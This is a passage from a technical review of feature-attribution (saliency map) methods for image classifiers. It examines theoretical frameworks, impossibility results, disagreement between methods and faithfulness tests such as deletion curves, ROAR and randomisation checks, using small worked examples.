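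Larger regions can make the methods agree, but only trivially. If one region covers the whole image, LIME and the summed IG map both return the photograph's score minus the replacement's score. In the ceiling example, both methods give 1 when the two pixels are in the same region.

### Eight methods as local linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend these links into a single account of eight methods. Each one, they argue, fits a linear model $g$ to the network near the image:

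$$g^* = \underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(S, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the image $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the network and the linear model after that change. The methods differ in which changes they use and in whether the linear model must match the network's scores or its gradients.

| Method | Altered copies of the image | What the linear model matches |
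|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | scores |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | gradients |
| Raw gradient | noise that shrinks to zero | gradients |
| IG | all pixels multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times input | all pixels multiplied by a number approaching 1 | gradients |
| LIME | random regions removed, similar copies count more | scores |
| KernelSHAP | random regions removed, Shapley weights | scores |
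| Occlusion | one region at a time | drops in the score |

SmoothGrad is an example of gradient matching. A linear model has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, and the $w$ with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients at noisy copies of an image is their mean, which is the SmoothGrad map.

The derivation for IG contains a gap. Han and colleagues multiply the image by $\xi$, match derivatives with respect to $\xi$, and obtain

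$$w = x \odot \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla S(x \odot \xi)\big].$$

In the paper's summary table, $\xi$ is one random number, but in the proof it is an array with one entry per pixel. If the entries are independent, the altered images fill the box between black and the photograph instead of lying on a line. In the ceiling example, three quarters of that box lies below the ceiling, so the formula gives (0.75, 0.375) instead of IG's (2/3, 1/3). If $\xi$ is a single number, its derivative is also a single number, and matching it determines only the sum of the two weights.

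The proof does give IG if we take a separate derivative for each entry of the array but use only arrays whose entries are all equal. With this repair, IG is an unusual kind of fit, because it uses derivatives in directions that leave the line. For example, the scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but IG gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second.

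Occlusion matches the account only loosely. In the formal definition, each copy keeps a single pixel, and fitting the score on those copies would give (1, 0.5) in the ceiling example. Han and colleagues recover occlusion's (0.5, 0) by fitting the drops in the score instead. Their model has one weight for each drop, so it fits perfectly whatever the drops are, and calling it an approximation of the network adds little.

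The linear models in this account also have no constant term. LIME normally includes one. Without the constant, LIME would give about (0.83, 0.33) in the example instead of (0.75, 0.25).

### No method fits every neighbourhood

From this account, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood of an image, its worst error is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood of that image.

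For example, suppose the score is $\min(1, x)$ for a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 2. The best straight line over this range is $0.5x + 0.25$, which is wrong by at most 0.25. The local explanation at $x = 1.5$ is the constant 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at $x = 0$. The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from the image to the input where the explanation's error is largest.

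This second neighbourhood may be very large, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails close to the image. It supports Han and colleagues' more modest conclusion that no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood. For a linear network, $d$ is zero and the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by whether their explanation of a linear model recovers the model itself. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights. The other five return weights times inputs, so they fail on continuous data such as pixel values. Han and colleagues also suggest a small change to the loss that would make IG pass by removing the multiplication by the image, leaving only the average gradient along the path.

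Requiring explanations to recover the weights works for someone who wants a copy of the function, but it doesn't answer Fong and Vedaldi's objection to gradient maps. It also favours sensitivity without an argument that shares are the wrong quantity.

Han and colleagues also warn that methods that only remove pixels can miss rapid variation in the score. For $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, removing the pixel leaves the score at zero, although the slope is $-\pi$. With a black baseline, IG also gives zero, because completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the change in score.

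Han and colleagues tested small networks on tabular data about life expectancy and home-equity loans, with 100 test cases per dataset. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient gave similar explanations and formed one cluster, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input formed another. The second cluster identified unimportant inputs better when the inputs ranked least important were set to zero, and the first did better when noise was added to them instead. They did not test image networks, but the weak overlap between LIME and IG on InceptionV3 suggests that methods in the second cluster would agree less there.

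Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not fit the account, according to Han and colleagues. Neither do maps that discard the gradient's sign, such as the original gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, because absolute values can't recover a negative weight. Learned masks are also missing, and they would be hard to add because they search for one edited image instead of fitting a model to many.

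### The impossibility theorem for complete methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete methods do not guarantee a reliable map even close to the image. If they did, a poor fit in some distant neighbourhood would matter little.

They consider a person who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the score responds when one pixel changes by up to $\delta$. The person has two possibilities in mind, for example that the score rises as the pixel brightens or that it falls. Let $p_0$ be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour and $p_1$ the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable network with that behaviour. The theorem states that

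$$p_0 + p_1 \leq 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no way of reading the map is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is complete, and it is "linear" in a limited sense: if the score is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
2. The pixel can vary continuously around its value in the image, and the baseline puts some weight on values more than $\delta$ away.
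3. The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Two scores, each a function of a single pixel, show why the theorem holds. The pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.1. Each score is linear between the values shown.

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
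|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second. Completeness requires the attribution to be $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ in both cases, so the map does not show this difference. Conversely, if the first score began at −1 instead of 0, its attribution would be 1.5, although it would behave the same near the image.

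Bilodeau and colleagues name IG and SHAP as methods that the theorem covers. Because the theorem requires only a limited form of linearity, it also covers Guided IG and Spectral IG with a black baseline, even though Guided IG violates the usual linearity axiom. Both methods satisfy the limited form because, on a sum of one-pixel functions, every path between two fixed images gives each pixel the change in its own function.

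Occlusion and region-removing LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them. The proof still applies if each region is one pixel and the replacement is the baseline, because both methods then also return 0.5 for the two scores above. The version of LIME that Bilodeau and colleagues treat as an exception adds noise to the inputs, as C-LIME does.

The raw gradient distinguishes the two scores, since their slopes at 0.8 are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that the gradient always detects whether a score is sensitive to a pixel within a sufficiently small radius. Their statement requires one radius for all networks, but their proof chooses the radius after fixing the network. For any fixed radius, a score can stay flat for half that distance and then rise steeply, so its gradient is zero even though the score is sensitive within the radius. The claim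 holds if there is a known limit on how fast gradients can change.

IG and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements. For the scores used in the proof, all complete methods give the same number, though that number is not an answer to the question. So the theorem does not show what Sarpong and Commey say it does in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable.

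### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. They take scores of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and conclude that a complete method's attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases. With $n = 2$ and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8, the signs differ in about 31% of cases. Their calculation assumes that the baselines average to zero, which the proposition doesn't state. With a single baseline of 0.9, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ in less than 1% of cases.

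Their experiments with trained networks give more direct evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 examples per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

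SHAP and IG did little better or worse than guessing on almost every dataset. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, which would make gradients more informative about their behaviour.

The image results concern individual pixels, sampled ten at a time. Changing a single pixel hardly affects the output of most image networks, and changes much smaller than 10% sometimes didn't alter the computed output at all. People usually read a saliency map by region, but this experiment doesn't show whether regional totals are equally uninformative.

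Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a rich class of networks. In response, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves what it calls a bleaker result, that standard attributions fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. Groups help when pixels act together, but they don't remove the problem in the one-pixel example, because a group containing only that pixel still gets 0.5 under both scores.

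Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative result to gradients in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. The result is consistent with the flaw in the gradient claim above, because a slope at one point constrains the surrounding scores only if we already know something about how quickly the slope can change.

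These theorems don't show that IG is wrong about the change in score between the baseline and the image. In the one-pixel example, the score rises by exactly 0.5 from black to the image under both functions, as IG reports. It would be a mistake to infer from this value how a small change to the pixel would affect the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering that question by changing the pixels and running the network again. Suppose an X-ray has a watermark covering ten pixels, and the network's output can't change faster than its inputs do. About 20,000 runs are then enough to test whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test has no false positives and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the test is practical only when someone already suspects a few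 particular pixels.

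## Can a comparison of saliency maps reach a different conclusion with another family?

Researchers use saliency maps to compare two networks, one network at two stages of training, or a network and a person. Such comparisons usually rely on a single attribution method. The choice of method would hardly matter if different methods gave nearly the same map for the same prediction.

### How far maps of the same prediction disagree

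In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought that attribution values could not be compared between methods, and instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

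Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, one map might give a dog 0.5, a ball −0.3, the grass 0.2 and the sky 0.1, while another gives them 0.6, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. The table compares the top three regions for the first four measures and all four regions for the last two. The right-hand column shows how closely LIME and KernelSHAP agreed for the network ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs.

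| Measure | What it computes | Example | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top regions that both maps have in common | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | share that also have the same rank | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | share in common with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same rank and sign | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.8 | 0.90 |
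| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 | 0.93 |

By contrast, pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed strongly. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, was 0.001 across all pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely a method divides the image.

Their experiment can't establish this, because the methods changed along with the resolution. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of regression with different weights, so they should agree more than methods from different families. The regions also came from hand-made outlines of objects, so a photograph may contain only a few. With three regions, two random lists of the top two share two thirds of their entries on average.

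Noise in unimportant pixels cannot easily explain the correlation of 0.001. If two maps highlighted the same tenth of the pixels and ranked the rest at random, their rank correlation would still be about 0.27. However, the definition of rank correlation does not specify whether pixels are ranked by signed or absolute values. With signed values, two maps with the same bright pixels but unrelated signs could have a correlation close to zero.

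Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with IG on ImageNet networks and found only partial overlap. This is closer to a test across families than the work of Krishna and colleagues, who never compared a pixel method with a superpixel method on images. Sarpong and Commey say Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across methods, but that figure doesn't appear in the 2022 paper.

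Krishna and colleagues also surveyed people about how they deal with disagreement between methods, using explanations of a small model that makes predictions about criminal defendants. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it disagreed with another method, but chose gradient times input only 7% of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date and whether its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, 12 used personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

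*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, warns that maps can closely agree and all be wrong. It adds that changing the settings of a single method can make its maps disagree.

### Three models of two pixels

Three small models show how the choice of method can decide the outcome of a comparison:

$$A = x_1 + x_2,$$

$$B = x_1 + x_2 + 3(1 - x_1)^2\,x_2,$$

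$$C = x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2.$$

All three give the white image (1, 1) a score of 2 and the black image a score of 0. With black as the baseline and the replacement, the attributions at (1, 1) are:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| IG | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) |
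| LIME, large width, no penalty | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 2.5) | (1, 1) |

For model C, the derivatives are $1 + 3(1 - 2x_1)x_2$ and $1 + 3x_1(1 - x_1)$, which equal −2 and 1 at the image. IG averages them along the line where both pixels have the value $t$:

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 + 3t - 6t^2\big)\,dt = 0.5, \qquad \int_0^1 \big(1 + 3t - 3t^2\big)\,dt = 1.5.$$

Occlusion and LIME use only images in which each pixel is white or black. For these images, $x_1(1 - x_1)$ is zero, so C returns the same scores as A.

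Comparing how A and C use the pixels therefore gives three different results. Occlusion and LIME show no difference between A and C. IG shows C relying three times as much on the second pixel as on the first. The raw gradient shows that brightening the first pixel raises A's score and lowers C's. SmoothGrad matches the gradient on the first pixel at any noise level, and with a standard deviation of 0.2 it gives C the map (−2, 0.88).

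If the study compares A with B, their gradients are the same, because the extra term in B has zero slope at the image. Occlusion now gives a large difference, because blackening the first pixel raises B's score from 2 to 4.

Repeating an analysis with a second method therefore helps only if that method can detect what the first one misses. Checking an occlusion comparison of A and C with LIME or KernelSHAP adds nothing, because those methods also query only images in which each pixel is fully black or white. IG would reveal the difference between A and C that all three miss.

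Changing a method's settings can also reveal the difference between models A and C. If occlusion replaces a pixel with grey (0.5) instead of black, A's map is (0.5, 0.5) and C's is (−0.25, 0.5). Learned masks can also reveal it if they allow intermediate values. In the preservation game with a penalty of 0.1 per pixel, the best mask keeps both pixels fully for A but dims the first pixel to 0.65 for C, because C's score peaks when that pixel is partly dark. In the deletion game, the best mask removes both pixels for both models.

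### Processing choices that create or hide differences

Even when two studies use the same method, the steps between the raw attributions and the final comparison can change the outcome.

The choice of target score matters when networks differ in confidence. Suppose two networks with two classes have identical logit gradients, but one gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.999. The factor $P(1-P)$ makes the probability gradients of the less confident network about 90 times as large. A study that added up the probability gradients over each image would report a large difference due entirely to confidence.

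Dividing each map by its own maximum removes that difference, but it can also remove one that matters. The maps (0.2, 0.1) and (2, 1) become identical, although one model responds ten times as strongly as the other. This particularly affects comparisons across training, because the logits may grow as the network learns. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted labels unchanged but doubles the logit's raw gradient, IG and occlusion maps. A rise in total saliency therefore needn't mean the network has started to use different pixels.

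Taking absolute values can change the order of the pixels. For model C, the signed gradient (−2, 1) ranks the second pixel higher, while the absolute gradient (2, 1) ranks the first pixel higher. The same choice arises when a program merges the three colour channels. Consider one pixel with channel attributions of 0.5, −0.4 and 0, and another with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Rule for merging channels | First pixel | Second pixel |
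|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Reducing the resolution of two different saliency maps can make them agree. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) highlight different pixels, but if the first two pixels form one region and the last two another, both maps average to (0.5, 0). Similarly, two networks that rely on different parts of a face can have similar maps if each map gives the whole face one value.

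Studies that summarise many images must also choose whether to rank regions within each image or average their attributions across images before ranking them. Suppose a skin lesion and a ruler beside it have attributions of 10 and 1 in one photograph, and 1 and 2 in each of two others. The lesion has the higher average, 4 compared with 1.67, but the ruler ranks first in two of the three photographs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), which uses regional attributions to look for accidental cues learned by a network, ranks within each image to reduce the influence of extreme values. The paper treats this as a design choice that could differ in other settings.

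### Thresholds: a study of skin images

Many comparisons turn a map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the threshold matters. Aksoy used seven methods to explain how a ResNet-18 classified 500 photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not. Aksoy rescaled every map to between 0 and 1, applied 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and divided the area shared by each mask and the outlined lesion by the total area the two cover. The last column in the table is the area under the curve of this overlap across all thresholds.

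| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 |
| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 |
| Blur IG | 0.1425 | 0.0785 | 0.0467 | 0.0979 |
| Guided IG | 0.1508 | 0.0788 | 0.0412 | 0.0968 |
| IG | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 |

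LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. XRAI's overlap is 78% higher than LIME's at 0.3, but LIME's is about 6% higher at 0.7. A researcher who tried only one threshold could therefore recommend either method. The overlap measures agreement with the lesion's outline, so neither result shows which map better reflects the network.

IG ranks last at all three thresholds, so the paper's claim that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points is misleading. The figure refers to the percentage difference between IG's score and its own area under the curve. This difference goes from −32.9% at a threshold of 0.3 to +202.7% at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 points.

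Aksoy attributes LIME's identical scores across thresholds to its use of superpixels, but a map whose superpixels have different values would still change with the threshold. The identical scores suggest that the study evaluated LIME's displayed mask of top regions, which contains only zeros and ones. LIME's threshold would then be the number of regions it displays. Its area under the curve is 10% lower than its overlap because the thresholds span a range of 0.9, and $0.9 \times 0.1565$ is 0.1409.

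In this study, LIME explained probabilities while the other methods explained logits, so part of the difference between their maps may come from the target score.

Aksoy recommends the area under the curve because it avoids choosing one threshold. The area still depends on how the map distributes its values. Suppose a map gives one pixel in the lesion a value of 1, the rest of the lesion 0.2, and everything else 0. The mask matches the lesion perfectly up to a threshold of 0.2 and then shrinks to one pixel, so the area is about 0.15. Taking the square root of every value keeps the pixels in the same order but raises the lesion's value from 0.2 to 0.45 and the area to about 0.4.

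Keeping a fixed share of the pixels avoids this problem, because rescaling doesn't change which pixels are brightest. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) keeps the top 5%, 15% and 25% of each map. The share still has to be chosen, and it should suit the size of the object. Size also changed the ranking in Aksoy's study, where Blur IG came second of seven on small lesions and sixth on large ones.

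### Comparisons repeated with another method

Some recent studies repeat a comparison of models using several attribution methods, but each of the three below omits at least one of the four families.

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, compared image generators by how easily people recognise their pictures as fake. For each generator, they trained a classifier to tell its images from real ones. They then combined the classifier's accuracy $a$ with $s$, a rescaled measure of the typical strength of its IG maps:

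$$a + a^{100}(1 - s).$$

A high score should mean that people rarely mistake the generated images for real ones. On four datasets, with 7 to 13 generators each, the score's correlation with the human error rate ranged from −0.69 to −0.96.

The correlation remained strong and significant when Ristori and colleagues replaced IG with SmoothGrad, a gradient method, or with GradientSHAP, a path method that averages the IG calculation over several baselines. It generally did not hold with Grad-CAM and two related methods, whose coarse maps tended to highlight the centre of the image for every generator. These methods still worked quite well on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide. Ristori and colleagues did not try occlusion, learned masks or LIME.

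This is a weaker test of the maps than it appears, because the formula includes the factor $a^{100}$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.95, the factor is 0.006, so the map hardly affects the score. At 0.999, it is 0.90. Accuracy doesn't depend on the attribution method, so part of the result would hold with any method.

The correlation also depended on how each map was summarised. On ImageNet, it was −0.69 with the median pixel, −0.58 with the mean and −0.45 with entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are. Ristori and colleagues write that all eight ways of summarising the maps gave significant correlations, but they mark 4 of the 32 results in their table as not significant.

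Re Depaolini and Hasson asked whether saliency maps can reveal what makes a computer-generated image look authentic to people. They froze the weights of six pretrained image networks and trained a small added network on each to predict human ratings. They trained ten versions for each architecture and explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion that averages over squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide.

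Maps from different versions of the same architecture were usually similar, but maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well. Someone who had studied only one architecture could have wrongly taken its stable map to show how people make these judgements. Some of that stability came from the study's design, because all ten versions shared the same fixed weights and differed only in the added part. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people make these judgements.

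Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn by trial and error to play games or control a simulated body. They added up the attributions of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or paddle in Pong, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of images. They used these averages to follow each object's importance through training and to compare learning algorithms and reward rules. Because the images stayed the same, any change in the averages had to come from the network's weights.

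Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation. They report reproducing their key results, including differences between learning algorithms, with raw gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. They also tested behaviour directly, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in the game Breakout. These tests matter because all the attribution methods could miss the same thing, as occlusion and LIME do for model C. They cite an earlier review that found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of such interpretations.

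The evidence on human gaze is thinner. According to Beylier and colleagues, a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues found that perturbation maps of programs playing Atari games became more like human gaze during training, and that this trend went along with better performance. The degree of similarity could easily change with another family, because a perturbation map made with soft patches is smooth, much like a typical gaze map, while a raw gradient map is grainy.

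Earlier medical work suggests that the best method can also depend on the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Arun and colleagues in which XRAI gave the most repeatable maps for the InceptionV3 network but performed differently on DenseNet-121. A ranking of networks by the stability of their maps could therefore change with the attribution method.

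### What a comparison must report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions. Each one matters for comparisons between models:

| Item to report | What can go wrong in a comparison |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and target score | One map explains a logit and another a probability. |
| 2. Features and display steps | One study ranks signed pixels and another ranks absolute totals for regions. |
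| 3. Baseline | A black replacement hides the difference between A and C, while grey reveals it. |
| 4. Meaning of a missing feature | One study hides an object and another paints a plausible background. |
| 5. Path or sampling scheme | A path that follows the model visits different images for each network. |
| 6. Axioms satisfied | Percentages of a total mean little if the attributions don't add up to the change in score. |
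| 7. Computing budget, seeds and uncertainty | Two runs of LIME on one network differ as much as the maps of two networks. |
| 8. Check that the map depends on the model | A map that mostly traces edges makes all networks look alike. |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Slight noise in the image changes the map more than switching networks does. |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Saturation darkens one network's gradient map but not another's. |

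Display steps are easy to overlook. Under the second item, authors should state whether they took absolute values, rescaled, smoothed or thresholded their maps. In their own worked example, which applies IG to a ResNet-50, Sarpong and Commey state only that the attribution is at pixel level.

They also recommend checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same score, use the same features and baselines, and treat missing features the same way. Each should use enough samples or steps that adding more wouldn't change the result. IG and SmoothGrad disagree in Krishna and colleagues' study. Their 400 steps and 200 samples pass this last check, but the two methods measure different quantities. By this standard, their correlation of 0.001 doesn't show that either is wrong, only that researchers can't substitute one for the other and expect the same ranking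 of pixels.

The checklist covers individual attributions, so a comparison of models needs more steps. The study should use the same images and processing steps for every model, and choose its summary statistic before seeing the results. It should also compare retrained copies of the same model, because a difference between two architectures means little if two copies of one architecture differ just as much. Finally, it should repeat the analysis with a method that queries the model differently, such as IG if the first method was occlusion, and report what was measured. For models A and C, this means reporting that blackening either pixel lowers both scores by 1, while dimming the first pixel halfway lowers A's score by 0.5 and raises C's by 0.25.

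## Can tests show which family is more faithful to the model?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, rather than what looks plausible to a person. No existing test settles which family is most faithful, because every test rests on its own assumptions about what makes a pixel important. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions.

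Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms over such tests because a bad result can have several causes. If the score collapses when a researcher alters the highest-ranked pixels, the cause may be the unnatural image rather than the loss of evidence. They were less concerned about this with linear models, which are too simple to react strangely.

Comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes has a different weakness. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf. A test that counts only attribution inside the butterfly's box as correct would treat the highlighted leaf as an error, although the network may use it.

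### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most popular tests along with RISE. As *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes them, deletion removes pixels in order of decreasing attribution and records the class probability as it goes. The result is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average score over the steps:

$$\text{Deletion} \approx \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} S\big(x^{(T_k)}\big),$$

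where $x^{(T_k)}$ is the image after replacing its $k$ highest-ranked pixels. A low value means that the score fell quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high value is better.

Both tests use only the order in which a method ranks the pixels. For the ceiling score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 0.5), IG, occlusion and LIME all rank the first pixel higher, so they get identical results, although only occlusion gives the second pixel no credit.

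The value that replaces removed pixels can decide which method does better on the test, even for a linear score. The classifier with weights of 4, 1 and −2 gives the image (0.2, 1, 0.5) a score of 0.8. Gradient times input, IG and occlusion with black references remove the second pixel first, while the raw gradient removes the first pixel first. The table shows the score before any removal and after each one.

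| Replacement | Gradient times input, IG, occlusion | Raw gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8, −0.2, −1, 0 (average −0.1) | 0.8, 0, −1, 0 (average −0.05) |
| Same pixel, darker by 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 (average 0.575) | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 (average 0.5) |

The raw gradient loses the comparison if the test blackens pixels but wins if it darkens them slightly. Blackening a pixel changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, whereas darkening each pixel by the same amount changes the score in proportion to its weight alone.

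In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for any linear model, gradient times input, IG, RISE and occlusion all reach the lowest possible deletion score when deleted pixels are set to zero (black). They also state that raw gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when the replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. As worded, this has the wrong sign, because such noise brightens pixels on average and so raises the score most where the weight is largest. The claim holds if the noise darkens the pixels.

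Image networks show a similar dependence. In *A matter of attitude* (2023), maps of the pixels that should be brighter to raise the score did better when the test replaced pixels with black, while maps of the pixels that should be darker did better when it replaced them with white.

Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably when they switched between replacing the deleted pixels with noise, single colours, shuffled patches and other fills. They saw the same instability with a vision transformer.

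The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this a strength. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to natural ones. A map can therefore score well on insertion by quickly making an image less unusual by this measure.

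The shape of a map also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours methods that pick out regions sharply, while RISE's more spread-out maps do well on insertion. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) reports that its own perturbation method had the best insertion scores, and describes this as expected because the method alters images much as the test does.

Some newer studies try to reduce the influence of the replacement. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements, which makes the result depend less on one choice but can hide a reversal like the one in the table. Picard and colleagues search for an image that produces zero activations just before the network's last layer, and use that as the replacement. This image removed information with less distortion than the standard replacements. But each network gets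 its own replacement image, so deletion scores are harder to compare between networks.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to address the problem of unrealistic altered images. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on such images, a drop in accuracy suggests that information was lost. They found that many popular methods, including raw gradients and IG, ranked pixels no better than chance.

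However, the retrained network is not the one that the map explains. Suppose every dog in a dataset wears a red collar, and the original network recognises dogs by the collar alone. A faithful map highlights the collar. Once the collars are removed from the images, a retrained network can learn to recognise the dogs by their faces. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map scores poorly.

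The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the new network learns that a collar-shaped grey patch means "dog", its accuracy stays high even though the map found the right pixels. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the dataset loses when the pixels a map highlights are removed, and the original network may have used different information.

### Randomising the network

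In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement, that a map should change when the network does. They compared maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively through the layers or in one layer at a time. The raw gradient of a linear score passes this test because it consists of the weights themselves. A second check compares maps from the original network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

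Some methods barely responded, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards (*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024). According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. For some of the others, numerical similarity measures detected a change even though the maps looked very similar to the human eye.

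Later work showed that the result depends on how researchers run the check. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to evidence that IG fails with absolute values but passes with signed ones. A small example shows why. Let the image be (1, 0.1) and the baseline black. The average gradients along the path are (0.5, −0.4) in the trained network and (−0.3, 0.6) in the randomised one:

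| Network | IG | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0.5, −0.04) | (0.5, 0.04) |
| Randomised | (−0.3, 0.06) | (0.3, 0.06) |

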